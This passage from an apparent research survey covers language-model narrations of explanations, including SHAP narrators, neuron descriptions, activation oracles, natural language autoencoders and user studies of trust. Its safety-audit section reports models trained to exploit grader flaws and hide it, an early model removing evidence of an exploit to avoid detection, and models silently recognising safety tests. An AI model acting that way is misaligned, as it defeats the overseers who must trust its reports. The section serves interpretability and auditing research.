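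TalkToModel is an early example of a chatbot that runs new computations to answer questions. The newer *SimXAI* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a language model with 8 billion parameters a set of 11 functions based on the question bank. One returns a prediction, another explains it, a third tests a changed input, and others retrieve facts about the training data or the performance of the model being explained. The language model decides whether a question needs a function, chooses one and fills in the details from the conversation, asking the user for any that are missing. It then puts the result into words.

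This moves the risk to the language model's choice of function. The model chose correctly for 86% of 462 single questions and wrongly for about 65. It did slightly better on small sets of longer conversations. Its answers reported the function's output faithfully 92% to 94% of the time. If the two kinds of error are independent, roughly four in five single questions would get a faithful answer from the right function. A wrong choice can be hard to spot because the reply may be a correct answer to a different question.

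The 86% also covers only the choice of function. If the applicant asked about 24,000 and the system tested 25,000, the choice would still count as correct. The reply should therefore state the input the system tested, as the first reply in the table does, so that the applicant can notice a mistake.

People use computed answers when they can ask freely. In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025), participants who talked to a language model used the what-if, counterfactual and SHAP tools more than those who followed a scripted dialogue. But the scripted dialogue always listed its questions in the same order, which may have steered its users towards other tools.

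Answering questions about data and performance requires documents more often than computations. In the hospital project, Liao and colleagues answered questions about training data with a panel giving its source, size, patient demographics and known gaps. Questions about performance were harder to answer. The clinicians wanted to know which patients the model handled badly, but the engineers doubted that a general description of its limits would be dependable, so the team displayed a confidence level for each prediction instead. Confidence levels are useful, but they don't show which groups the model serves worst, and a narrator that reports them should make that clear.

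No function can answer a question of judgement, although people can prepare some of the answer in advance. When the clinicians asked how to lower a patient's risk, the explanation method suggested changing features such as past emergency visits. The team blocked features that nobody can change, and medical experts linked others to practical help, such as information about a pneumonia vaccine. If an applicant asks whether it is fair to count renting against them, the narrator has no basis for judging the policy's fairness, but it can report that renting added 8 points to the risk and refer them to someone at the bank.

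Declining is the least developed of the three responses. In Nguyen and colleagues' procedure, the language model either calls a function or answers from its own knowledge, with no separate step for refusing. They test the choice of function, the faithfulness of the wording and the use of earlier conversation, but not whether the system declines when it should. Prompting alone may not be enough, since most of the unsupported claims remained when Zhu and colleagues tried a stricter prompt.

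A researcher could use models A and B to build a simple test. The researcher would give a narrator the SHAP table for a loan of 30,000, which is the same for both models, and ask what the model would predict for 25,000. Any definite prediction would count as an error, because nothing in the prompt could justify it. The test would also need questions that the table does answer, since a narrator that refused every question would otherwise get a perfect score.

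A designer can have ordinary code, rather than the language model, decide whether to answer a follow-up question. The code could let the language model answer general questions, such as "What is a deep learning model?", from its own knowledge, with a label saying so. Such questions made up about a quarter of those in *Conversational Explanations*, and refusing them would only frustrate people. If a question is about this applicant or the model being explained and matches no function, the code could return a fixed refusal. The refusal should identify the missing information and name the person or department that can supply it, since Sipos and colleagues found that people often wanted to know who was behind the system.

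## Can language models faithfully describe the internals of other models?

When the prediction model is itself a language model, another language model can describe the numbers computed inside it instead of a SHAP table. These descriptions often get the general subject right, but they contain many false details and rarely identify what caused the prediction model's behaviour.

As a language model processes a text, each layer turns every token into a long list of numbers, called an *activation*. Narrators describe these numbers at four levels.

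| What the narrator describes | Example of a description |
|---|---|
| A neuron, a unit that outputs one number | "Years, specifically four-digit years" |
| A learned feature, a pattern across many neurons | "Texas" |
| A circuit, a chain of features leading to an output | "Dallas leads to Texas, which leads to Austin" |
| A whole activation | "A playful poem that will probably end with 'rabbit'" |

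The numbers in a model's activations have no labels, unlike those in a SHAP table, so a narration can't be checked against them directly. Researchers instead test a description by using it to predict something, such as when a neuron will be active. They can also change the activations and check whether the model's behaviour changes as the description implies.

### Describing single neurons

In 2023, Bills and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4 describe about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older language model with 1.5 billion parameters. Their method has four steps:

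1. Collect the texts in which the neuron is most active.
2. Have GPT-4 write a short description of what activates it.
3. Have GPT-4 use the description to predict how active the neuron will be in a set of texts.
4. Score the description by the correlation between the predicted and real activity.

Each score came from only ten texts, the five in which the neuron was most active and five chosen at random. This sample can hide serious errors. Suppose GPT-4 describes a neuron as responding to "days of the week", and the neuron behaves as follows in 10,000 texts.

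| Texts | Number | Real activity | Predicted activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mention Friday | 20 | 8 to 10 | 10 |
| Mention another day | 100 | 0 | 10 |
| Mention a ship | 80 | 1 to 3 | 0 |
| Everything else | 9,800 | 0 | 0 |

The five strongest texts all mention Friday, with activity of 10, 10, 9, 9 and 9. The five random texts will probably come from the last row, where both the prediction and the real activity are zero. The correlation is then above 0.99. Yet the neuron is active in only 20 of the 120 texts that mention a day, and the description covers only 20 of the 100 texts in which the neuron is active. The description is wrong about 180 of the 10,000 texts, or 1.8%, so the chance that five random texts include at least one of them is

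$$1-(1-0.018)^5\approx 0.09$$

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) looked for such errors in 300 descriptions that scored at least 0.8, which put them in the top 0.6%. For each description, GPT-3.5 listed words that fitted it, and the researchers checked whether those words activated the neuron. They also searched a large collection of texts for words that activated the neuron and checked whether the description covered them. On average, the neurons responded to 64% of the words that fitted their descriptions, and the descriptions covered 50% of the words that activated the neurons. Higher scores did not predict better results, although all 300 scores were within a narrow range.

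Huang and colleagues also tested whether GPT-2 XL used the neurons as described. For example, they could take the neurons described as responding to years and set them to their values for the year 2000 while the model processed "The year after 2023 is". If the model uses those neurons to represent the year, it should answer 2001. On most tasks, changing neurons chosen by GPT-4's descriptions affected the output no more often than changing randomly chosen ones. Changing neurons chosen because their activity closely tracked the concept had a much larger effect, so the descriptions had missed neurons that mattered to the output.

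GPT-4 may be only part of the problem, because single neurons may be the wrong thing to describe. Huang and colleagues found no task in which changing one neuron changed the model's behaviour. The descriptions were also hard to test because their wording was vague, and more than 30% contained the phrase "related to". It is unclear, for example, whether "mentions of pizza and related food items" includes pasta.

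### Learned features and their attributions

A single neuron often takes part in many unrelated patterns. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network used to find these patterns. It learns a large dictionary of features and rebuilds each activation from a few of them. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) points out that the training rewards only accurate rebuilding, so the features need not mean anything to a person.

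A person or a language model labels the features afterwards, usually by reading the texts in which each is most active. Researchers then test a label by how well it predicts the feature's activity. A label can pass this test by describing something that often appears alongside whatever activates the feature, then fail on data where the two don't occur together.

Once features have labels, a developer can calculate their SHAP values and have a narrator write that a "praise" feature made a review seem positive. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) tested how well such values describe the language model. They trained a small classifier to judge movie reviews from GPT-2 Small's learned features and used SHAP to find which features influenced the classifier. They then changed those features inside GPT-2 Small and measured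 how this shifted its preference between "wonderful" and "awful" as the next word.

The results for 116 features, using a neural network as the classifier, were as follows.

| Comparison | Correlation |
|---|---|
| SHAP and two other attribution methods with each other | 0.42 to 0.80 |
| Size of the SHAP value and size of the real effect | 0.28 |
| Direction of the SHAP value and direction of the real effect | −0.16 (not significant) |

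The attribution methods agreed with each other much more than SHAP agreed with the measured effects. So even if a narrator copied every sign from this SHAP table correctly, it would tell readers almost nothing about which way a feature pushes GPT-2 Small. SHAP was better at detecting additions than removals. It scored 0.79 at distinguishing changed features from others when the researchers added an emotional clause to a neutral sentence (guessing scores 0.5), but 0.52 when they deleted an emotional word.

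This study covers one layer of one small model on one task. The SHAP values explained the classifier, whereas the intervention measured GPT-2 Small itself, so part of the mismatch may come from differences between the two.

### Narrating a circuit

Circuit analysis is the search for the small part of a model that produces a specific behaviour. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda explain in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* that features usually combine very many neurons, so a circuit traced neuron by neuron can become too large to study. An *attribution graph* makes the circuit manageable by showing features as points and their estimated influence on each other as arrows.

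Šekrst and Geld describe a graph that Lindsey and colleagues (2025) made of how Claude Haiku 3.5 named the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, a "Texas" feature became active before the model answered "Austin". When Lindsey and colleagues replaced this feature with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

A language model can label the points in such a graph and summarise it with a sentence such as "The model identified the state as Texas and then named its capital." This sentence can be wrong in three ways, and each needs a different check.

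| Possible error | Check |
|---|---|
| The "Texas" label is wrong | Test the feature on many texts, including ones where the label predicts no activity |
| The narrator misread the arrows | Compare the summary with the graph |
| The graph misdescribes the model | Change the feature in the original model and observe the answer |

Only the comparison with the graph resembles the automatic checks for SHAP narrations, and it tests just whether the narration matches the explanation. The third check is necessary because researchers build these graphs from a replacement model, which they train to imitate the original using more readable parts. Šekrst and Geld argue that two models can produce the same outputs through different steps, so a good imitation may still give a false account of how the original works. Even the California test leaves some doubt, since the feature the researchers changed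 belonged to the replacement model.

Making a graph takes considerable human effort for each prompt. Automatic summaries would reduce the reading, but researchers would still have to run interventions to confirm them.

### Putting whole activations into words

Newer narrators receive the activation itself. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models, called oracles, to answer questions about the activations of other copies of the same model. The researcher copies activations from the prediction model, inserts them into the oracle's prompt at placeholder tokens and adds a question, such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" The oracle learns from about a million examples with known answers. These cover the instructions the prediction model was following, yes-or-no classifications, and the words just before or after the activation.

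A *natural language autoencoder* (NLA) doesn't need questions or known answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two models together:

1. The narrator receives one activation and describes it in a few short passages.
2. The reconstructor reads only this description and tries to rebuild the activation.
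3. The narrator earns a higher reward the closer the rebuilt activation is to the original, and the reconstructor learns to reduce the remaining error.

They measured success by the fraction of variance explained:

$$\text{FVE}=1-\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\hat{h}\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\bar{h}\rVert^2}$$

Here *h* is the original activation, *ĥ* is its reconstruction, and *h̄* is the average activation. A score of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means the reconstructor did no better than always returning the average. The NLAs for three Claude models scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

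Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* uses this indirect test because nobody knows what an activation encodes, so a description's accuracy can't be checked directly. Šekrst and Geld object that a good reconstruction shows only that the description contains enough information to identify the activation. In one case, the NLA's description of an activation from a text about Korean historical records named a chronicle that the text didn't mention. A false detail like this can still help the reconstructor because it points to the right subject. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting false but relevant claims harmed the reconstruction more than deleting unrelated ones.

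NLAs made false claims about the input text at a substantial rate, which stayed roughly flat during training. Claims about the general theme were more reliable than names or quotations, and claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. These patterns come from claims about the text, which anyone can check. It is unknown whether they also hold for claims about the model's reasoning.

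Extra training can reduce the false claims. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) added a judge that rewarded true statements about the text and penalised false ones. Using the judge only briefly, at the end of training, improved accuracy substantially. When they used it throughout training, the NLA made fewer false claims mainly by becoming vague. One description changed from naming particular universities and a Korean club to "likely university setting involving students or program involvement".

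Further experiments partly answer the objection about identification. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, reordered them and translated them into French, and the reconstructions became only slightly worse, so the information was mostly in the ordinary meaning of the words and not in a hidden code.

The researchers also edited descriptions to change the model's behaviour. Claude Opus 4.6 had received a prompt that rewarded even numbers, and it gave an even number although the user asked for an odd one. The researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in the description, rebuilt an activation from each version, and added the difference between the two to the model's own activation. Opus 4.6 then gave odd numbers more often. They interpret this as evidence that the description captured what the model believed about the reward. Šekrst and Geld accept that the activation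 affected the answer but argue that the edit may have worked like a new instruction, which would not show that the model held a belief.

### Do the descriptions contain privileged information?

A description is most useful if it contains *privileged information*, which is information about the prediction model that an observer could not learn from the input text or by prompting the model. A narrator can appear to provide this when it has only worked out the input text from the activation and answered from its own general knowledge.

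Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, found that some common tests can't show whether a narrator is describing a model's internals or giving answers it could get from the input text alone. On questions about facts such as a country's currency, a narrator trained to read activations answered 64% correctly with Llama 3.1 8B, the same as that language model given only the text. With Ministral 8B, the narrator scored 61% and the text-only version 68%. The researchers also trained a model to reconstruct the text from the activations. On most of the tasks, answers based on this reconstructed text were about as accurate as the narrator's.

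They then created a test that a narrator couldn't solve with general knowledge. They trained the prediction model on biographies of invented people and asked a narrator about the model's activations. The narrator hadn't seen the biographies. The results for country of origin with Llama were as follows.

| Invented people | Narrator with activations | Text only |
|---|---|---|
| Details typical for their names | 72% | 36% |
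| The same details, shuffled between people | 3% | 2% |
| Made-up names and made-up details | 0% | 0% |

The narrator did well only when it could guess the country from the name. When the details were shuffled, its answers matched the original, more stereotypical ones better than those the prediction model had learned. Some SHAP narrators similarly restored the usual sign when a table contradicted their general knowledge.

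In the opposite experiment, only the narrator learned the made-up facts. It should have scored zero, because the prediction model hadn't learned them. Instead, it gave the made-up answer in 12% to 45% of cases, depending on the question, attributing what it had learned itself to the prediction model.

The zero in the table could mean that the activations didn't contain the facts in a usable form, rather than that narrators can't convey privileged information. A related experiment supports this possibility, since a simple classifier trained directly on the activations did no better overall than the narrators.

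There is also evidence that oracles sometimes report privileged information. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen and colleagues tested an oracle on models that had learned to give hints about a secret word without stating it. The oracle named the word in 21% of cases, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that examined the models' internals. The word was not in the prompt, so the oracle could not have found it by reconstructing the prompt. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that on many other tasks, an oracle that only reconstructs the surrounding text can do as well as one that genuinely reads the activations.

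Bazzani and Mossing studied information that is in the text but that the prediction model has trouble reporting. They asked Qwen3-8B to estimate a blog author's age group, the period in which a book was written, and an essay writer's native language. With almost every wording of the questions, it answered more accurately from NLA descriptions of its own activations than from the texts. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen3-8B from the texts alone. The descriptions therefore revealed information that Qwen3-8B had trouble reporting when asked, but an auditor could have learned it by having a stronger model read the text.

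### Can descriptions predict behaviour?

A description may be about the right subject but not explain what the model did. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested this on behaviour that arose naturally in conversations. For example, Gemma 3 27B misread a computer function whose inputs were named "max" and "min", and gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 attempts. After the researchers renamed the inputs "a" and "b", it made the mistake in one of 30 attempts.

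In the test, Claude Opus 4.8 saw the original conversation and a proposed edit, and predicted whether the edit would change the behaviour. In some versions, it could also consult an activation oracle, an NLA or labelled features from a sparse autoencoder. None of these tools improved its predictions. The result was the same for two prediction models and when GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro made the predictions. Several of the researchers had helped develop the oracles and NLAs, so they had little reason to prefer this outcome.

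The descriptions usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but not the connection between them. When an edit did change the behaviour, the NLA's description explicitly stated the cause in only 0.6% of cases. Karvonen and colleagues suggest this is why such tools do better at finding secrets that researchers have trained into a model. A secret word stands out because it is unrelated to the prompt, whereas the cause of natural behaviour is often an ordinary part of the prompt.

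Opus 4.8 could not change the prompt or the activations during the test, because that would have amounted to running the experiment it was supposed to predict. The result is therefore evidence against reading descriptions as causal explanations, but not against using them to choose experiments.

### Use in safety audits

Anthropic already uses NLAs in this way. Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, its researchers used them to investigate why early versions sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or other languages. The descriptions mentioned Russian long before the model wrote any. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training data, and they found translated prompts paired with answers still in the original language.

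In another case, they gave Opus 4.6 a calculator that wrongly returned 492. The model reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the conflict. The NLA's descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before using the tool, and an attribution graph supported this. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues later examined the published case studies, including these two, and concluded that Opus could have guessed each cause from a description of the behaviour alone. The NLA may still have saved time, but the cases don't show that it was necessary.

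A more controlled test used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained to exploit known flaws in the system that graded its answers, and to hide that it was doing so. Automated auditors with an NLA could find the root cause of this behavior without seeing the training data, while sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. But the researchers had implanted this secret deliberately, and these tools find implanted secrets most easily.

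Researchers have continued to use NLAs with newer models. Bazzani and Mossing report that during Claude Opus 4.8's training, NLA descriptions revealed apparent reasoning about a grader that neither the prompt nor the output mentioned. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview removed evidence of an exploit it had written, and the descriptions presented this as an attempt to avoid detection. Claims about motives are the hardest to verify because there is no text to compare them with.

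Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried to verify one such claim, that Opus 4.6 sometimes recognises a safety test without saying so. They sampled 50 tokens from each transcript and counted the model as aware if any of the 50 descriptions referred to a test. By this measure, the model was aware in more than 5% of transcripts in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those it never mentioned a test in its output. The rate generally fell when they made the prompts more realistic. Šekrst and Geld reply that an activation that merely responded to artificial-looking prompts would produce the same pattern, even if the model had no belief about being tested.

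NLAs can also miss what an auditor is looking for. Each description takes about 500 tokens to write, so describing every token becomes impractical for transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens. In a test that gave Opus 4.6 an opportunity for blackmail, descriptions of 50 sampled tokens showed less awareness than the model's own written output, apparently because few of those tokens came from the relevant passage. Šekrst and Geld warn that a regulator might treat the absence of a suspicious description as evidence of innocence, which could be a mistake in a case like this one.

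## Do people understand more from prose than from charts, and can they spot errors?

Laypeople answer some questions about a prediction better from prose than from a SHAP chart. Few studies have tested whether they notice when the prose is wrong.

Understanding a prediction, noticing an error in its narration, and liking the text are separate outcomes. Suppose the bank's narration is correct except for one sentence, "The income of 48,000 raised the risk slightly." The applicant may find the text clear and convincing, and may understand the prediction well enough to answer that the loan amount mattered most, but still believe the false sentence about income.

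To measure whether readers notice errors, researchers need texts with known errors, and they have to count both the errors readers catch and the correct texts they reject. A single accuracy figure is not enough because if 8% to 20% of narrations contain an error, as Claude Sonnet 4.6's scores suggest, a reader who accepts every text is right 80% to 92% of the time without catching any errors.

### Liking the text

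Martens and colleagues tested their GPT-4 stories in four surveys. The best-known figure comes from 66 laypeople on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each saw two predictions with a list of the features and a SHAP-based story, and was asked whether the story was a convincing interpretation. They said yes in 93.2% of cases, but they had no SHAP chart or rival text to check the story against. In the journal version, Martens and colleagues report that over 78% found counterfactual stories about tabular data convincing.

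In another survey, 36 data scientists saw the SHAP values and chart alongside the stories, and found the stories convincing in 77.8% of cases. Either their expertise or the chart could explain the lower figure. Only 39% said the stories made them more confident in their own understanding, but 92% expected the stories to do this for a general audience.

A third survey shows that a story's appeal depends little on its source explanation. Martens and colleagues asked 82 laypeople to explain why a classifier had mislabelled six images, then showed them GPT-4's version. People rated GPT-4's story at least as convincing as their own in 75.4% of cases when it had the counterfactual explanation, and in 66.8% when it had to guess without one. They judged each story in about 5 seconds, which left little time for scrutiny.

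Lukassen and colleagues cite work in which users were as satisfied with placebo explanations, which contain no useful information, as with ones they could act on. In *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection*, 11 of 12 cardiologists found a narrated SHAP report on a normal heartbeat plausible. The survey did not compare the report with a chart alone or include a deliberately faulty report, so it measured only the cardiologists' impression of the report they saw.

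### Understanding the prediction

The fourth survey by Martens and colleagues is the most useful because three of its four questions had right answers. Sixty-eight laypeople played the role of a bank employee and answered each question twice about different loan applicants, once from a story and once from a SHAP chart.

| Question | Correct with story | Correct with chart |
|---|---|---|
| Which one-sentence summary best explains the assessment? | 83.8% | 33.8% |
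| How would a change in two features affect the decision? | 64.7% | 48.5% |
| Which statement matches the story or chart? | 67.6% | 61.7% |
| Would you grant the loan? (agreement with the model) | 44.1% | 44.1% |

Only the first two differences were statistically significant. The 50-point gap on the first question is large, but the prompt had told GPT-4 to end every story with a summary, so story readers could match one summary to another, while chart readers had to compose their own. Sparing readers that step is a real benefit of prose, but a narrower one than helping them understand the model.

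The result for the second question is harder to interpret. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that SHAP values alone generally can't show how changing a feature would affect a prediction. Readers of the stories may have done better because GPT-4 added general knowledge about credit, but that knowledge would mislead them about a model that behaves unusually.

The same survey shows why people's impressions are a poor substitute for such questions. Although 72% of respondents favoured the stories for speed, they took about 11% longer to answer from stories than from charts. That difference was not significant, but it does not support the impression that stories are faster.

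There is no standard measure of how well end users understand an explanation, as *ContextualSHAP* (2025) points out, and many researchers just ask people whether they feel they understand. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) asked 128 people this about seven explanation charts, on subjects from credit risk to faulty circuit boards. Participants saw each chart once alone and once beside a text by GPT-5.6 Sol, and rated the statement "I understand how the model works" from 1 to 5. The average rating was 3.61 for the charts alone and 3.96 with the text. It rose for all seven charts, and it rose most among people who rarely used explanation tools.

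Truss and colleagues accept that the texts may have produced only an illusion of understanding. The texts also contained information missing from the charts. Each explained how to read its chart, and the one about circuit boards added that such heatmaps had improved human inspectors' accuracy. A fixed caption with reading instructions might have produced part of the gain. Participants spent only about 5% longer on pages with the text, a difference that could be due to chance, so few of them can have checked the text against the chart line by line.

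Prose can appeal to readers even when no language model writes it. In *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension*, Rago, Palfi and colleagues (2024) showed predictions of cancer risk to members of the public and medical students. Some explanations were SHAP charts, and others used Occlusion-1, a simpler method that resets one feature to a healthy patient's value and measures how much the risk changes. The Occlusion-1 results appeared either as a chart or as template sentences, such as "loss of appetite increased this risk by 11.287%".

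The sentences did better than the SHAP charts, but the Occlusion-1 charts did not, so the format seems to have mattered more than the method. Rago and colleagues also built an objective test of comprehension, but the advantage they emphasise is in subjective comprehension and trust. They cite a study by Szymanski and colleagues in which laypeople preferred charts but often misread them.

Clinicians may need less help with charts. In *Interpretability of an FDA-authorized AI/ML sepsis diagnostic tool improved by SHAP values*, Watson, Staples and colleagues (2026) asked 30 clinicians, half of them nurses, to interpret SHAP values for real patients. The clinicians were correct in 235 of 240 cases. The study did not test a prose version, and several of its researchers, including Watson, had also worked on the tool's development study, *FDA-authorized AI/ML tool for sepsis prediction*. Still,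 the result is strong evidence against the idea that SHAP charts are unreadable without narration.

In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, some cardiovascular professionals found the axis labels and units of a SHAP chart unclear, but most called it intuitive after a brief explanation. Experts in *The explanation dialogues* (2025), a study of explanations under European data protection law, had more trouble. Some found the SHAP plots confusing, and one reported usually understanding written text better.

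Clinicians who have seen several formats often want both prose and charts. In *CHiRPE* (2026), which describes a system for analysing clinical text, experts rated charts of symptoms with narrative summaries as the most interpretable format. *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025) reports that 63 surgeons and physicians were most willing to accept a system's advice when it came with a clinical explanation. But accepting the advice doesn't show that they understood the explanation, since doctors can also accept bad advice.

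None of these studies tested loan officers. The best-supported choice for the bank is to give applicants a written explanation and trained staff a chart with a reading guide, plus prose if they want it.

### Noticing that the text is wrong

Studies of narration often lack convincing evidence that it helps people detect a model's errors, according to *Don't Just Translate, Agitate* (2025). They also rarely test whether readers detect errors in the narration itself. In the closest test, Feustel and colleagues asked experts and laypeople to rate the factual correctness of chatbot answers.

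The researchers took 20 questions that users had asked a chatbot in real conversations about a credit decision or a diabetes risk. Five questions were about SHAP values, five about counterfactuals, five about similar cases and five about background knowledge of the subject. The chatbot had answered from templates. The researchers had a GPT model write a second answer to each question and told it to use only the information in the prompt. The paper names this model as both GPT-4o and GPT-4.1.

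Nine experts and 11 laypeople took part, though not all of them rated every answer. They saw the conversation, the prediction and the source explanation, and rated both answers from 1 to 5. They were told to treat any claim not found in this material as incorrect, however plausible it sounded.

Both groups found the language model's answers more coherent, plausible and useful than the templates. Laypeople gave the model's answers an average usefulness rating of 3.94, compared with 2.49 for the templates. The ratings for factual correctness were different.

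| Source explanation | Experts: template | Experts: language model | Laypeople: template | Laypeople: language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP values | 4.55 | 2.35 | 3.91 | 3.29 |
| Counterfactuals | 4.49 | 3.68 | 3.17 | 3.77 |
| Similar cases | 4.60 | 4.20 | 3.17 | 3.80 |
| Background knowledge | 4.52 | 4.60 | 4.09 | 4.29 |

Experts rated the narrated SHAP answers far below the templates. Laypeople's ratings showed no significant difference, and they still preferred the narrated version.

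Laypeople may still have noticed something wrong. They rated the narrated answers as less correct than the templates only in the SHAP category. That difference wasn't significant (p = 0.09), but with 35 ratings of each version, a moderate difference could easily miss significance. However, Feustel and colleagues suggest that the rating was lower because the templates referred readers to the graph and the narrated answers didn't.

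The language model's mistakes came from an unusual chart design. To make the SHAP chart easier for laypeople, the researchers had flipped its axis so that positive bars pointed towards the good outcome. The prompt described this in words, but the model sometimes followed the usual convention and treated blue bars as negative. A table with plain signs and a stated outcome would avoid this confusion, so 2.35 is not a typical score for narrated SHAP values.

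The ratings are also unreliable. Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement between raters, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. For factual correctness it was 0.02 among experts and 0.04 among laypeople, even though the researchers used only the three raters in each group who agreed most. Experts agreed somewhat more about the SHAP answers, at 0.30. Technical faults kept some SHAP graphs from appearing and left gaps in the ratings, so the researchers added raters for some types of explanation. Only three experts and four laypeople gave complete ratings for all 20 dialogues.

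The study reports average ratings and doesn't count known errors, so it can't show what share of the errors either group caught. It does support the conclusion that laypeople can prefer a text that experts consider wrong, even when shown the source explanation.

Real applicants usually have only the narration, and common errors may fit what they expect. In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, most errors about the direction of a factor's effect presented a strength as a reason for refusal, and someone who has just been refused expects to read reasons for refusal.

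### Predicting what the model will do

Predicting the model's other outputs is a stricter test of understanding than a rating, because a prediction is either right or wrong. In June 2026, Hong and Roth used this test to compare narrated attributions with *rationales*, which are reasons a model writes for its own answers. Their plain template also beat a fluent rewrite on this test.

GPT-5 mini stood in for the reader and predicted how three small language models would answer a second question about a passage. The table shows how many percentage points each explanation of the first answer added to GPT-5 mini's share of exactly correct predictions, over 1,204 question pairs.

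| Explanation | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template quoting the most influential sentence | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| The same kind of evidence, reworded by GPT-4o mini | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Template quoting the most influential word | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |
| Rationale written after the answer | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Step-by-step reasoning written before the answer | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |

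Step-by-step reasoning helped the most, but much of the information it conveyed wasn't specific to the model. Llama's reasoning improved predictions of its own answers by 24.0 points and predictions of the other two models' answers by an average of 18.2 points. About three-quarters of the benefit carried over to the other models, probably because the reasoning clarified the passage. A narration of a loan decision could similarly improve a reader's predictions by teaching them about lending in general rather than about the bank's model.

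In one of the paper's examples, the second question asked when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded, but the passage mentioned only an Office of Western Medicine. GPT-5 mini first predicted that the model would answer 1890. After reading the model's reasoning, which mentioned the mismatch, GPT-5 mini correctly predicted that the model would give no answer. The reasoning already covered the subject of the second question, so it may have revealed the answer.

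Hong and Roth also trained smaller models to imitate the original models, with and without their explanations. Only the step-by-step reasoning consistently helped, so the benefit of the sentence templates may depend on the kind of test. They leave open how closely GPT-5 mini's predictions match those that people would make.

Explanations that help on average can still mislead in particular cases. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, models' explanations of their own answers generally helped other models predict the explaining models' behaviour. But about 7% of the explanations from frontier models, and about 15% of those from two small models, led every predictor to the wrong answer.

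### Who can check a narration?

Applicants can't recognise a reversed direction in a narration, so the bank can learn little from a lack of complaints. Staff ratings are not much more informative if they only record whether a text seems good. Analysts rate the money-mule system's texts from time to time, but the texts could score well on such ratings even if they got directions wrong.

Experts who have the source explanation are a better check, but Feustel and colleagues' raters disagreed with one another, which is a reason not to rely on one person's overall impression. A more specific task may help, such as comparing each narration with its source data. *Explainable AI for Mental Health Emergency Returns* (2025) compared 100 narrations with patient records and SHAP rankings and found one error, a risk factor given as 92 instead of 93. The comparison must have been careful to catch so small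 an error, but the researchers planted no errors, so we don't know what it missed. One data scientist surveyed by Martens and colleagues also thought checking a story against the numbers was easier than writing one from scratch.

Code can do most of this comparison, as it does in the system by He and Martens, so the bank's reviewers could concentrate on added reasons and words like "slightly". If they also have to check ranks, directions and values, they should have the table beside the text and mark each claim separately. The bank can measure how many errors reviewers catch by planting a few false sentences in the texts they review.

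## Do narrations make people rely on a model too much?

Written explanations usually make people follow a model's predictions more often, including wrong predictions in several trials. But few of those trials used narrated attributions, and the most direct test of narrations used language models as readers instead of people.

*Appropriate reliance* means following a model when it is right and rejecting its output when it is wrong. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *From Text to Trust*, measure *overreliance* as the share of wrong predictions that a person follows, and *underreliance* as the share of right predictions that the person rejects. Accuracy alone can hide a change in either. For a yes-or-no decision,

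$$\text{accuracy}=p\,a+(1-p)(1-o)$$

Here *p* is the share of predictions that are right, *a* is the share of right predictions that the person follows, and *o* is overreliance. Suppose a loan officer reviews 100 applications and the bank's model is right about 70 of them. Without narrations, the officer follows 56 of the 70 right predictions and 15 of the 30 wrong ones, and so decides 71 cases correctly. With narrations, the officer follows 63 right predictions and 21 wrong ones, and decides 72 correctly. Accuracy rises by one percentage point while overreliance rises from 50% to 70%.

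Someone who agrees with a model may have reached the same answer independently. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* therefore asks people to decide before they see the prediction. It then measures how often people who were wrong switch when the model is right, and how often people who were right keep their answer when the model is wrong.

### Five experiments with language models as readers

In May 2026, Lukassen and colleagues tested whether narrations that score well on text quality also help with decisions. They again used forecasts of a French household's electricity use, this time for 60 weeks. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 each narrated the SHAP values for every week. The same two models then acted as the readers and made 2,730 judgements, with no human participants.

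The first four experiments measured accuracy on different tasks:

1. **Judging a forecast.** The reader estimated whether the forecast's error was under 5%, 5–15%, 15–30% or at least 30%.
2. **Judging a forecast with an irrelevant text.** The task was the same, but some readers received a narration written for a different week.
3. **Predicting a change.** The researchers altered the three most influential inputs, and the reader predicted whether the forecast would rise, fall or stay about the same.
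4. **Learning from examples.** The reader studied five earlier weeks, with or without narrations, and then judged a new forecast that had no narration.

In the comparisons below, readers always had the input features and SHAP values, whether or not they also had a narration.

| Experiment | Correct without narration | Correct with narration |
|---|---|---|
| Judging a forecast | 41.7% | 39.2% |
| Judging a forecast, second experiment | 45.0% | 47.9% (45.8% with the irrelevant text) |
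| Predicting a change | 53.3% | 57.9% |
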